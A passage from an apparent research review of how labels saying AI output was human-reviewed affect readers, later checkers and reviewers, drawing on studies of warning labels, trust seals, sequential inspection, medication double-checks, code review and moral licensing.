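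Two news experiments discussed in the review show a similar split. Aslett and colleagues (2022) gave people ratings of news sites from NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess them. After three weeks, the ratings had not measurably changed how much low-quality news people read or whether they believed false claims. Prike and colleagues (2024) showed people a credibility score for each source, and they became better at telling true claims from false ones. Scores like these differ between good and bad sources, unlike an identical "reviewed" label on every article.

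### What readers infer from a missing mark

A mark can also change how people judge items without it. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) examines the effect of putting warnings on some false headlines on a social network but not others. Readers may assume that fact-checkers have examined the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

It can be logical to trust a headline more because it has no warning. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are false, and that fact-checkers examine half of the 100, including 25 of the false ones, and make no mistakes. They put warnings on those 25. Of the 75 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so a reader should now give each of them a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. That estimate is right for the 75 as a group, but it also makes the 25 false headlines that nobody checked more believable.

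The first experiment had 5,271 American participants, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants shown no warnings gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. The group shown warnings gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a warning and 0.229 to those without one. These effects are small, perhaps because many people missed the warning.

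The second experiment used a bold red "FALSE" stamp, and 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| | False, stamped | False, unstamped | True, unstamped | True, stamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | | 29.8% | 40.9% | |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% | |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 46.0% |

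When only "FALSE" stamps appeared, people were more willing to share unstamped headlines, whether true or false, than when there were no stamps, and 38% thought fact-checkers had verified those headlines. When "TRUE" stamps appeared as well, only 16% thought so, and people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps.

Warnings can therefore backfire if they cover too few of the false headlines. If a warning lowers sharing by w and its absence raises sharing by i, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only when they cover more than i / (i + w) of them. The figures in the table give 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or about 32%, close to the one-third that Pennycook and colleagues suggest. The accuracy ratings in the first experiment give about 21%. Both estimates assume that the effects stay the same as coverage changes. They may not, because readers who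 know that most headlines go unchecked have less reason to trust an unmarked one.

A review label is closer to the "TRUE" stamp, so it may make people trust unlabelled output less. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 33% of the errors in AI drafts lowers the error rate from 20% to 13.4%. If an organisation reviews half of its drafts without labelling them, a well-informed reader should expect an error rate of 16.7% in any draft. If the organisation then labels the reviewed half, that reader should trust it slightly more and the rest slightly less.

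The balance between these two effects depends on how common the label is:

| Share of drafts with a label | Expected error rate without labels | Improvement for labelled drafts | Loss for unlabelled drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.3% | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 16.7% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 90% | 14.1% | 0.7 points | 5.9 points |

When few drafts carry a label, it mostly helps those drafts, but once it becomes common, it mostly hurts the drafts without it. Both reactions are reasonable if the label is accurate and readers know what its absence means.

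Readers often won't know whether an unlabelled article was written by AI. If some articles are labelled "written with AI and reviewed by an editor", a reader may conclude that a person wrote all the others. Suppose a newspaper has 600 human-written articles, 5% of which contain an error, and 400 AI drafts. It reviews and labels 300 of the drafts and publishes the other 100, 20% of which contain an error, with no review and no label. A reader who takes every unlabelled article for human work will expect an error rate of 5%, but the true rate for unlabelled articles is 7.1%. Here the missing label makes the riskiest articles look safer, as the missing warning did for false headlines.

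El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) raise this concern about AI labels in general in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*. Some evidence supports it for images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that AI labels made people more likely to believe misleading images made without AI, and suggested the implied truth effect as one possible cause. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines.

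The "TRUE" stamps come closest to testing a positive mark, but they were only used together with "FALSE" stamps, and participants in that group were told explicitly that unstamped headlines had not been checked. Readers of AI output rarely get such a clear explanation.

### Who seeks a seal

The calculations so far assume that organisations put labels on work they have reviewed properly. A seal can mislead even careful readers if the least trustworthy organisations are the keenest to display it. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where people who expect to make claims are more likely to buy a policy.

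Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known company certifying websites. He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated software gave each site's registration form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

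| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. An email address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah, received 485 messages a week, either from the site or from others it had passed the address to. Another certified company made advertising software disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal.

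By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a visitor trust a site slightly less. Even so, about 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy, so a visitor who relied on the seal would usually have had no trouble.

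TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to get a seal and every certified site had to change something before getting one. It also objected that many of the worst offenders were no longer on its list, according to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006). Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A more basic objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe assessed different things. TRUSTe's rules covered how a site described and handled personal data. They did not ban spyware or limit how many emails a site sent, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that visitors treat a seal as a sign of good business practice in general. If he is right, the seal could be accurate about privacy policies and still mislead most people who saw it. A label such as "Reviewed by an editor" can mislead in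 the same way when the editor corrected only the language.

Medical reviewers used to award a seal called HONcode to health websites that met their standards. The systematic review of credibility labels cites two studies of the seal. In one, sites with the seal did not give more accurate advice on snake bites than sites without it. In the other, Spanish websites about spinal cord injuries did not have better or more readable information if they had the seal.

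### What keeps a seal informative

TRUSTe's seal survived, although seals should lose their value once people notice that they are unreliable, and organisations should then stop paying for them. Edelman suggests that it survived because some visitors learn slowly or never learn. Early members included respectable companies, and their reputation made the seal attractive to less respectable ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests. The untrustworthy share of members was 2.2% a year later and 3.4% by January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour over that time.

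Charging for a seal does not necessarily keep dishonest sites out. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, but honest and dishonest sites paid on the same scale, and a dishonest site may gain more from looking safe. A seal separates the two only if it is harder to get for sites that don't deserve it, as when they would have to change how they work to pass an inspection.

Certifiers also have to actually inspect what they certify. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements and users' complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and by its own account none required a site to change anything. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers that charge for each seal earn nothing when they reject an applicant.

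Finally, the holder must face a realistic risk of losing the seal. TRUSTe revoked two seals in ten years, or roughly one member in 4,000 each year. Suppose a seal earns a dishonest site an extra $10,000 a year after the fee. At that rate of revocation, the threat would deter the site only if losing the seal cost it more than $40 million. If a yearly audit had a 50% chance of exposing the site, a loss of more than $20,000, or two years of the seal's benefits, would be enough.

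A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the American Better Business Bureau network, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local branch, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed evaluation. Only 3 (about 1%) of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy. That is promising, but with so few sites it could be due to chance. In the regression limited to sites with forms or downloads, the estimated link between the seal and trustworthiness was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

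The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. An organisation that sends thousands of AI-drafted messages a day would face the same problem if it wanted outsiders to check each one thoroughly, although it could have auditors check a random sample.

### From older marks to reviewed AI output

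The selection problem probably applies to human-review labels too, and may be worse. TRUSTe was a separate company, whereas a publisher usually awards its own review label, free and without an outside audit. An AI company or website with a poor reputation also has the most to gain from reassuring readers. But selection matters only where organisations can choose whether to use the label. A hospital system that adds the same line to every AI-drafted message isn't choosing which messages to label.

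People are also likely to be slow to learn that a review label is unreliable, as they were with TRUSTe's seal. People who receive 485 emails a week know that something is wrong, even if they don't know which site to blame. But a reader may never find out that a sentence in a reviewed article is false, so a label could keep an undeserved reputation for longer than the seal did.

The null results for preprints and blue ticks are a weaker guide to the effect of disclosing human review. "Reviewed by a doctor" is much easier to understand than "preprint", and unlike a blue tick it is a claim about the content, so it could have a stronger effect than either. But Reis and colleagues found no measurable benefit from stating that a doctor had revised a chatbot's advice, so failure to understand the label can't be the only reason people give little credit to a claim of review.

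The implied truth effect is the hardest to transfer, because its direction depends on what people believe about unlabelled text. Seeing review labels on other text should make them trust unlabelled text less if they assume it is unreviewed AI output, but may make them trust it more than they should if they assume a person wrote it. Those assumptions will differ between a newspaper and a chatbot.

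Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, provide one encouraging example from outside the laboratory. They studied an economics course at a British university that gave students AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". A teaching assistant the students knew by name had compared every item with the course materials and had vague or inaccurate parts regenerated. In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use the materials, but not to stop checking them.

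Marks, out of 50, were about 2.3 points higher than Dang and Nguyen would have expected without the materials, and weaker students gained most. The study can't show how much the label contributed, because no group received the same materials without it. The students' accounts of their checking come from an assistant's notes of informal conversations, and nobody tested whether the students would have spotted a mistake the teaching assistant had missed.

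## What later checkers do when they know of an earlier review

A later checker has a duty to look for errors even if a label says that someone has already looked. Knowing about the earlier review can weaken the check, because the checker may put in less effort, or may look just as carefully but let the first reviewer's verdict influence their own. Most of the evidence comes from people who inspected images, machines or medicines after a colleague. None of the experiments told later checkers that a person had reviewed an AI's text, so the results apply to review disclosures only by analogy.

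### Less effort

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In classic experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than alone. As Cymek explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when they merely repeat someone else's work. A second check can easily meet all these conditions, because two people missed any error that slips through, and the second checker often finds nothing that the first overlooked.

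In an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997) that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Checkers may rely more on what they see of a colleague's work than on what they hear about it. Bertović (2016) had people look for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component that a first inspector had already examined. Some were told that this inspector was highly experienced, and others only that it was another person. The first inspector had found just 66% of the flaws, which both groups could see for themselves, and the two groups found about the same number of flaws. A flattering label may therefore do little harm when a checker keeps finding the reviewer's mistakes, but a checker who has never worked with the reviewer can judge only by the label.

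Cymek and Manzey (2022), in *Sequential human redundancy*, tested whether seeing the first checker's results changes how second checkers work. Participants juggled three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including checking the quality of chemicals. In one experiment, second checkers did not see their partner's ratings, and they worked as hard as people who checked alone. In another, second checkers saw the ratings of a partner who was almost always right. They checked substantially less and missed more of the remaining defects. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for.

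In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone. Cymek and Manzey ran the hidden and visible versions as separate experiments, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a single randomised comparison would.

Cymek repeated the comparison with a single task, again in two separate experiments with about 20 people per group. Participants searched 320 images of visual noise resembling a mammogram for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. The images stayed blurred until participants moved a sharpening tool over them, which let Cymek record how much of each image they examined and for how long.

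In the visible version, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to cover every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Worked alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 9, results hidden | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 |
| Targets found out of 9, results visible | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
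| Seconds per image, results visible | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| False alarms in 320 images, results visible | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

The first row averages all four quarters of the images, while the second covers only the last quarter, when the marks had stopped. Nobody seems to have loafed when the results were hidden. When the results were visible, second inspectors spent 21% less time per image than first inspectors, but they spent almost as much time as people working alone and found about as many of the unmarked targets.

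Seeing a colleague's results therefore harmed detection much less here than in the chemical plant. Cymek suspects that workload explains the difference, since people with several tasks have more reason to save effort on one that somebody else has already done. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in detection. People who check reviewed AI drafts usually have plenty of other work, so the chemical plant may be the better guide.

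In both studies, second checkers had an almost perfect partner, at least at first. Checking less carefully after such a partner is sensible, because few errors remain. Real reviewers of AI output miss far more, but a later checker learns this only by finding the errors they missed. A checker who becomes less careful too early will find fewer of those errors and may conclude that checking less carefully was safe.

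### Looking without noticing

Later checkers can also become less attentive without working any faster. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, marking the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the boards, but five of the 24 defects in the last quarter were unmarked.

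The students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. But both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried hard. The researchers think that students in the robot group kept moving the tool over the boards but took in less of what it revealed. If so, an employer who logs how long checkers keep a document open could miss the decline.

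The result needs a larger replication because it rests on five defects per person and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The first inspector was also a machine, so the students may have shown automation bias rather than the loafing people show with a human partner. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations without analysing them. Either way, the experiment is relevant to AI work, where the earlier reviewer is often another AI.

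### Individual feedback and the cost of loafing

Loafing depends partly on whether people expect anyone to notice. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people monitored an automated process that made 144 decisions, while also doing two other tasks. People who were solely responsible for the monitoring fully verified an average of 112 decisions, compared with 85 for people who believed a partner was monitoring the same process. Together, the two members of a pair verified an average of 125 different decisions, not significantly more than one person alone.

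Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, compared people who worked alone, people who shared the task in pairs, and people who shared it and expected feedback on their individual performance. Those who shared the task without expecting this feedback individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected feedback individually performed about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

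These partners worked at the same time, so neither knew what the other had verified. A later checker knows that the earlier review is finished, which could make loafing more tempting. But individual feedback may well help later checkers too. To give it, an organisation has to find out what each checker missed, for instance by planting errors. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, mainly to make threats less rare for screeners.

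Loafing by a second checker rarely cancels the whole benefit of having one. In the earlier example, 20% of the AI drafts contain an error. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 33% of the errors when working alone. One reviewer leaves 13.4% of the drafts wrong. A second who is just as careful, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, lowers that to 9.0%. If the second catches 22% fewer errors because of the earlier review, as in the robot experiment, 10.0% of the drafts are still wrong.

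The danger is greater when the later checker is much better than the earlier one. Suppose a colleague first catches 10% of the errors, and the drafts then go to an expert who would catch 60% alone. If the expert now catches less than about 56% of the remaining errors, the drafts end up worse than if the colleague had never looked.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Cymek and colleagues report a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

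### Double-checks of medicines

Children's hospitals provide the best evidence from real workplaces because they have used double-checks for decades. In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and patient separately. In a primed double-check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether this is the right dose of morphine.

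In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of them. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the doses then compared each dose with the patient's medical record.

| What nurses did when a double-check was mandatory | Doses | Share |
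|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always double-checked doses when the rule required it, but hardly ever independently. Among these doses, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the association was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). Only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It included just 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence on whether independent checking reduces errors.

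For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. When they did, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses who ask for a second check may be more careful. They may also have a particular doubt, which gives their colleague something specific to check. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

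*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies said whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the first checker tells the second what to expect.

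Both sides in the debate over mandatory double-checks can therefore cite weak evidence. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an opinion article by researchers in the field, describes a hospital that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. If most of the checks there had been primed, as in the study by Westbrook and colleagues, the hospital may have lost very little by dropping the requirement. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues, argues that a shortage of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks, and that hospitals should use them judiciously.

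Simulations give a clearer answer, because researchers can plant the errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. The team that wrote the opinion article ran another simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs checking independently caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single checkers, but the pairs took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines.

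However, only experienced nurses benefited from working in pairs, catching 82.5% of the errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67.0% in pairs and 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. That conflicts with the Berlin experiments, in which people did not loaf as long as the results stayed hidden. Checking independently may keep nurses from copying each other, while junior nurses still rely on a colleague to catch errors.

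Organisations can't easily tell from their records how a second check was done. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, points out that research often counts a documented second check as adherence, regardless of how independent or thorough it was. Nurses skip or rush checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and a lack of available colleagues. A second name on an AI draft likewise may not show how that person reviewed it.

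### Borrowed judgement

A second checker who works hard can still add little if the first verdict influences their own. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from at least two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of chemotherapy. A nurse influenced by a colleague may instead compare the syringe with what the colleague just said about it. Someone who compares an AI draft with the first reviewer's approval instead of the patient's record is in a similar position.

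The value of a second approval depends on how often the second reviewer would have objected without knowing about the first review. Suppose again that 20% of drafts contain an error, and that each reviewer catches 33% of the errors, withholds those drafts and never objects to a correct one. The second reviewer judges some drafts independently and copies the first reviewer's verdict on the rest.

| Approvals | Share of approved drafts that are wrong |
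|---|---|
| First reviewer only | 14.3% |
| Two, the second always independent | 10.1% |
| Two, the second copied half the time | 12.3% |
| Two, the second always copied | 14.3% |

A reader who sees two names can't tell which of the last three rows applies. The first of those rows is also optimistic, because people who never communicate may still miss the same errors.

The same problem arises when people average numerical estimates. If n estimates are equally accurate on average and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, two estimates are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.82, and no number of estimates is equivalent to more than two.

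People don't seem to allow for a lack of independence when others agree with them. In *Spurious consensus and opinion revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, showed them other people's estimates and let them revise their own. Some saw an independent sample of estimates, while others saw estimates that the researchers had chosen for being close to their first answer. The second group ended up more confident but less accurate. They appear to have responded to the agreement and neglected how it had come about. A second reviewer who defers to the first also creates a consensus that contains less information than it appears to, although the consensus in the study came from selection rather than deference.

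The Berlin letter search is weak evidence that second checkers rely on the first checker's judgement even when they keep up their effort. Compared with people working alone, second inspectors who saw their partner's marks spent only 8% less time on each image but raised 73% fewer false alarms. They seem to have been reluctant to mark anything their partner had left unmarked. This caution avoided mistakes, since their partner never marked anything wrongly. Cymek did not test whether second inspectors would also have accepted false marks.

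A senior first reviewer may add to the effect. In interview studies of medication checks that Cymek cites, staff said they tended to defer to authority, and Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question medicines that a senior colleague has prepared. A nurse checking an AI-drafted message marked "reviewed by a doctor" could be just as reluctant to question it, though no study described here has tested this.

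### Hiding the first result

An organisation can prevent borrowing by blinding the second check, so that the checker does not know what the first reviewer concluded. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blinded and unblinded second readings in a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands. According to Cymek, blinded reading was marginally better at detecting cancers but also led to slightly more false alarms.

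As one would expect, two independent readers notice more between them, including more things that turn out to be harmless. In the letter search with hidden results, pairs found 71% of the targets and people working alone found 40%, but pairs also raised 3.0 false alarms instead of 1.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An extra scan is worth doing to find a cancer, but querying many correct sentences to find one wrong comma wastes an editor's time.

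Hiding the first inspector's results from the second may not always make a pair more accurate. In the last quarter of the two letter-search experiments, pairs found 70% of the targets with the results hidden and 67% with them visible. But these scores were calculated, because no two participants worked together. For the visible version, Cymek combined the targets found by real first inspectors with those found by second inspectors who saw scripted marks instead of their partner's. Second inspectors might have behaved differently if they had seen their partner's real marks, which covered fewer than half of the targets.

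*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 people, who worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Reviewing AI text involves a good deal of analysis, but it is unclear from the study's summary whether independence helps more with one kind of task.

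A blinded check also lets an organisation use the overlap between the two reviewers' lists to estimate how many errors both have missed.

### Second opinions about AI advice

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, people followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or a second AI model.

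When people could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion, in some cases they relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. Similarly, on the hospital wards, optional double-checks were associated with fewer errors, while mandatory ones were not. In both settings, the people who asked may have known where help was needed.

A second opinion makes people doubt an AI mainly by disagreeing with it. A review label can't have quite the same effect, because a reviewer who objected to a sentence would usually have changed it before adding the label. Later checkers therefore nearly always see only agreement, which is more likely to reduce their doubt than to raise it.

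### Approvals and comments in code review

Both processes can affect everyday work in software teams. Several developers may review the same change to a program, and each can normally see earlier reviewers' comments and approvals.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an existing comment distracts the next reviewer. They asked 85 developers to review a code change, and some of them saw a comment that pointed out a bug. If the comment concerned a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, developers who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that kind and no less likely to find bugs of other kinds.

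A long list of AI comments may be more distracting. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2024), 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-generated review as a starting point. Those who had the AI's review concentrated on the places it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than people who started from scratch, but did not report a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then, so a current one would probably flag more of the serious problems. That would make it more useful, but would give people even less reason to look elsewhere.

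The two results are compatible. Reviewers learn from a single comment what kind of mistake to look for. A full review seems to show them where the mistakes are, so they may treat it as complete and neglect the rest of the code, as inspectors may neglect the unmarked parts of an image.

Neither experiment tested a bare approval, which is the closest equivalent to a review label. A bare approval doesn't point the next reviewer to a kind of bug or a place to start, so it can't serve as a reminder, but the reviewer can still take it as a sign that little remains to be found. Bare approvals are becoming more common in some places. At the software company He and colleagues followed, the typical reviewer came to approve about twice as many changes without comment. If a team requires two approvals and the second reviewer can see the first approval, the team may get much less protection than the rule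 implies.

### When knowing about an earlier review helps

Knowing about an earlier review helps a later checker most when it shows which parts nobody has examined. Suppose an AI-written report contains 12 errors, six in each half, and the first reviewer had time to read only the first half. The second reviewer also has time for only one half, and can choose the unread one if they know what the first reviewer covered.

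| Share of errors each reviewer catches | Second reviewer finds in the first half | Second reviewer finds in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.3 errors | 2 errors |
| Three quarters | 1.1 errors | 4.5 errors |

The second reviewer should read the second half in either case, but the choice of half matters far more if the first reviewer was good. If the label is only "reviewed", the second reviewer may well start at the beginning and repeat the first reviewer's work. If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, rereading the first half will find even fewer errors than the table shows.

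Double-checks can miss errors because they leave out steps. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the patient although nurses could have intercepted them at the double-check. In 14 cases, the nurses double-checked the step containing the error but did not recognise that it was wrong. In the other 15, they apparently did not double-check that step. A note of which steps the first nurse had verified would not have helped with the 14, but it might have drawn attention to some of the 15.

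Seeing an earlier review can also teach people what to look for. Cymek suggests letting trainee screeners work second, after a colleague who is good but not perfect. The trainees would learn what a target looks like from the colleague's marks, and by occasionally finding a missed target, they would learn that a second search is worth the effort. A new editor could learn the same way from a senior colleague's corrections to AI drafts.

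A later checker can get both independence and guidance by reviewing the output before seeing the first verdict, writing down any objections, and only then reading the first reviewer's notes to see what either of them missed. This takes longer than reading the notes first, so it makes most sense when an overlooked error would have serious consequences.

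## How disclosure changes the conduct of producers and reviewers

People who draft or review AI output often know that a notice will tell readers about the review. Knowing this could make them less careful, because they feel they have already done the right thing or expect someone else to find the errors. It could also make them more careful, because their name is on the result. Nearly all the evidence comes from research on other subjects, such as prejudice, paid advice and journal refereeing.

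### Moral licensing

Moral licensing means feeling freer to behave less well after doing something good. Monin and Miller (2001) made the idea well known with experiments in which people had a chance to show they weren't prejudiced. Afterwards, they were more likely to act on racist or sexist stereotypes, for instance when choosing whom to hire. An editor who has just published a candid note about using AI might similarly feel entitled to skim the next draft.

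In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average moral licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person with a "licence" would behave worse than a randomly chosen person without one about 59% of the time. But published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that null results were less likely to be published.

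Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Donnelly (2024) notes in *Moral Licensing* that Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, confirmed Monin and Miller's result but found a smaller effect. Blanken and colleagues failed three times to reproduce another well-known result, that people who write about their own good qualities then give less to charity or cooperate less. Each attempt had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the expected effect.

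Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct the average moral licensing effect for missing null results. One reduced it to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They suspect the true value lies between the two. Another estimate, from 2024, was 0.11.

Moral licensing may be stronger when other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.65 when other people could observe the participants and 0.13 when they could not. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. The researchers suggest that people who have made a good impression can behave slightly worse without losing it. The observed and unobserved experiments also differed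 in other ways, so observation may not be the cause.

Readers of a review disclosure can see the notice but not the checking. Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2024) studied a similar mix of visible and hidden conduct in a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment, and found that good conduct in public led to more selfish conduct in private. This suggests that a public notice could make reviewers feel free to check carelessly, although the experiment did not involve reviewing.

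Licensing may also depend on how much sacrifice the good deed requires. Donnelly cites work by Gneezy and colleagues (2012) in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while deeds that required some led people to go on behaving well. If that holds for reviews, the greatest risk comes from notices that take no effort, such as the line that UC San Diego's software adds to patient messages by default.

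### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on licensing by disclosure, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in full. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators in valuing six jars of coins, worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

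An estimator earned $5.00 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they shared the estimator's interest in accuracy. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Every adviser also privately recorded an honest estimate, with a bonus for accuracy.

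| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

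Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by an average of $3.32 when the estimator didn't know about the conflict and by $7.10 when the estimator did. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00 but the estimators' guesses by only $1.33, so estimators discounted about two thirds of the extra exaggeration, which was not enough to protect them.

The effect on advisers is clearer than the harm to estimators. Each group had only 21 to 24 advisers, and the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students also tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. Cain therefore also measured the estimators' errors against what advisers without a conflict privately believed the jars were worth. By that measure, disclosure increased the average error from $4.52 to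 $6.20.

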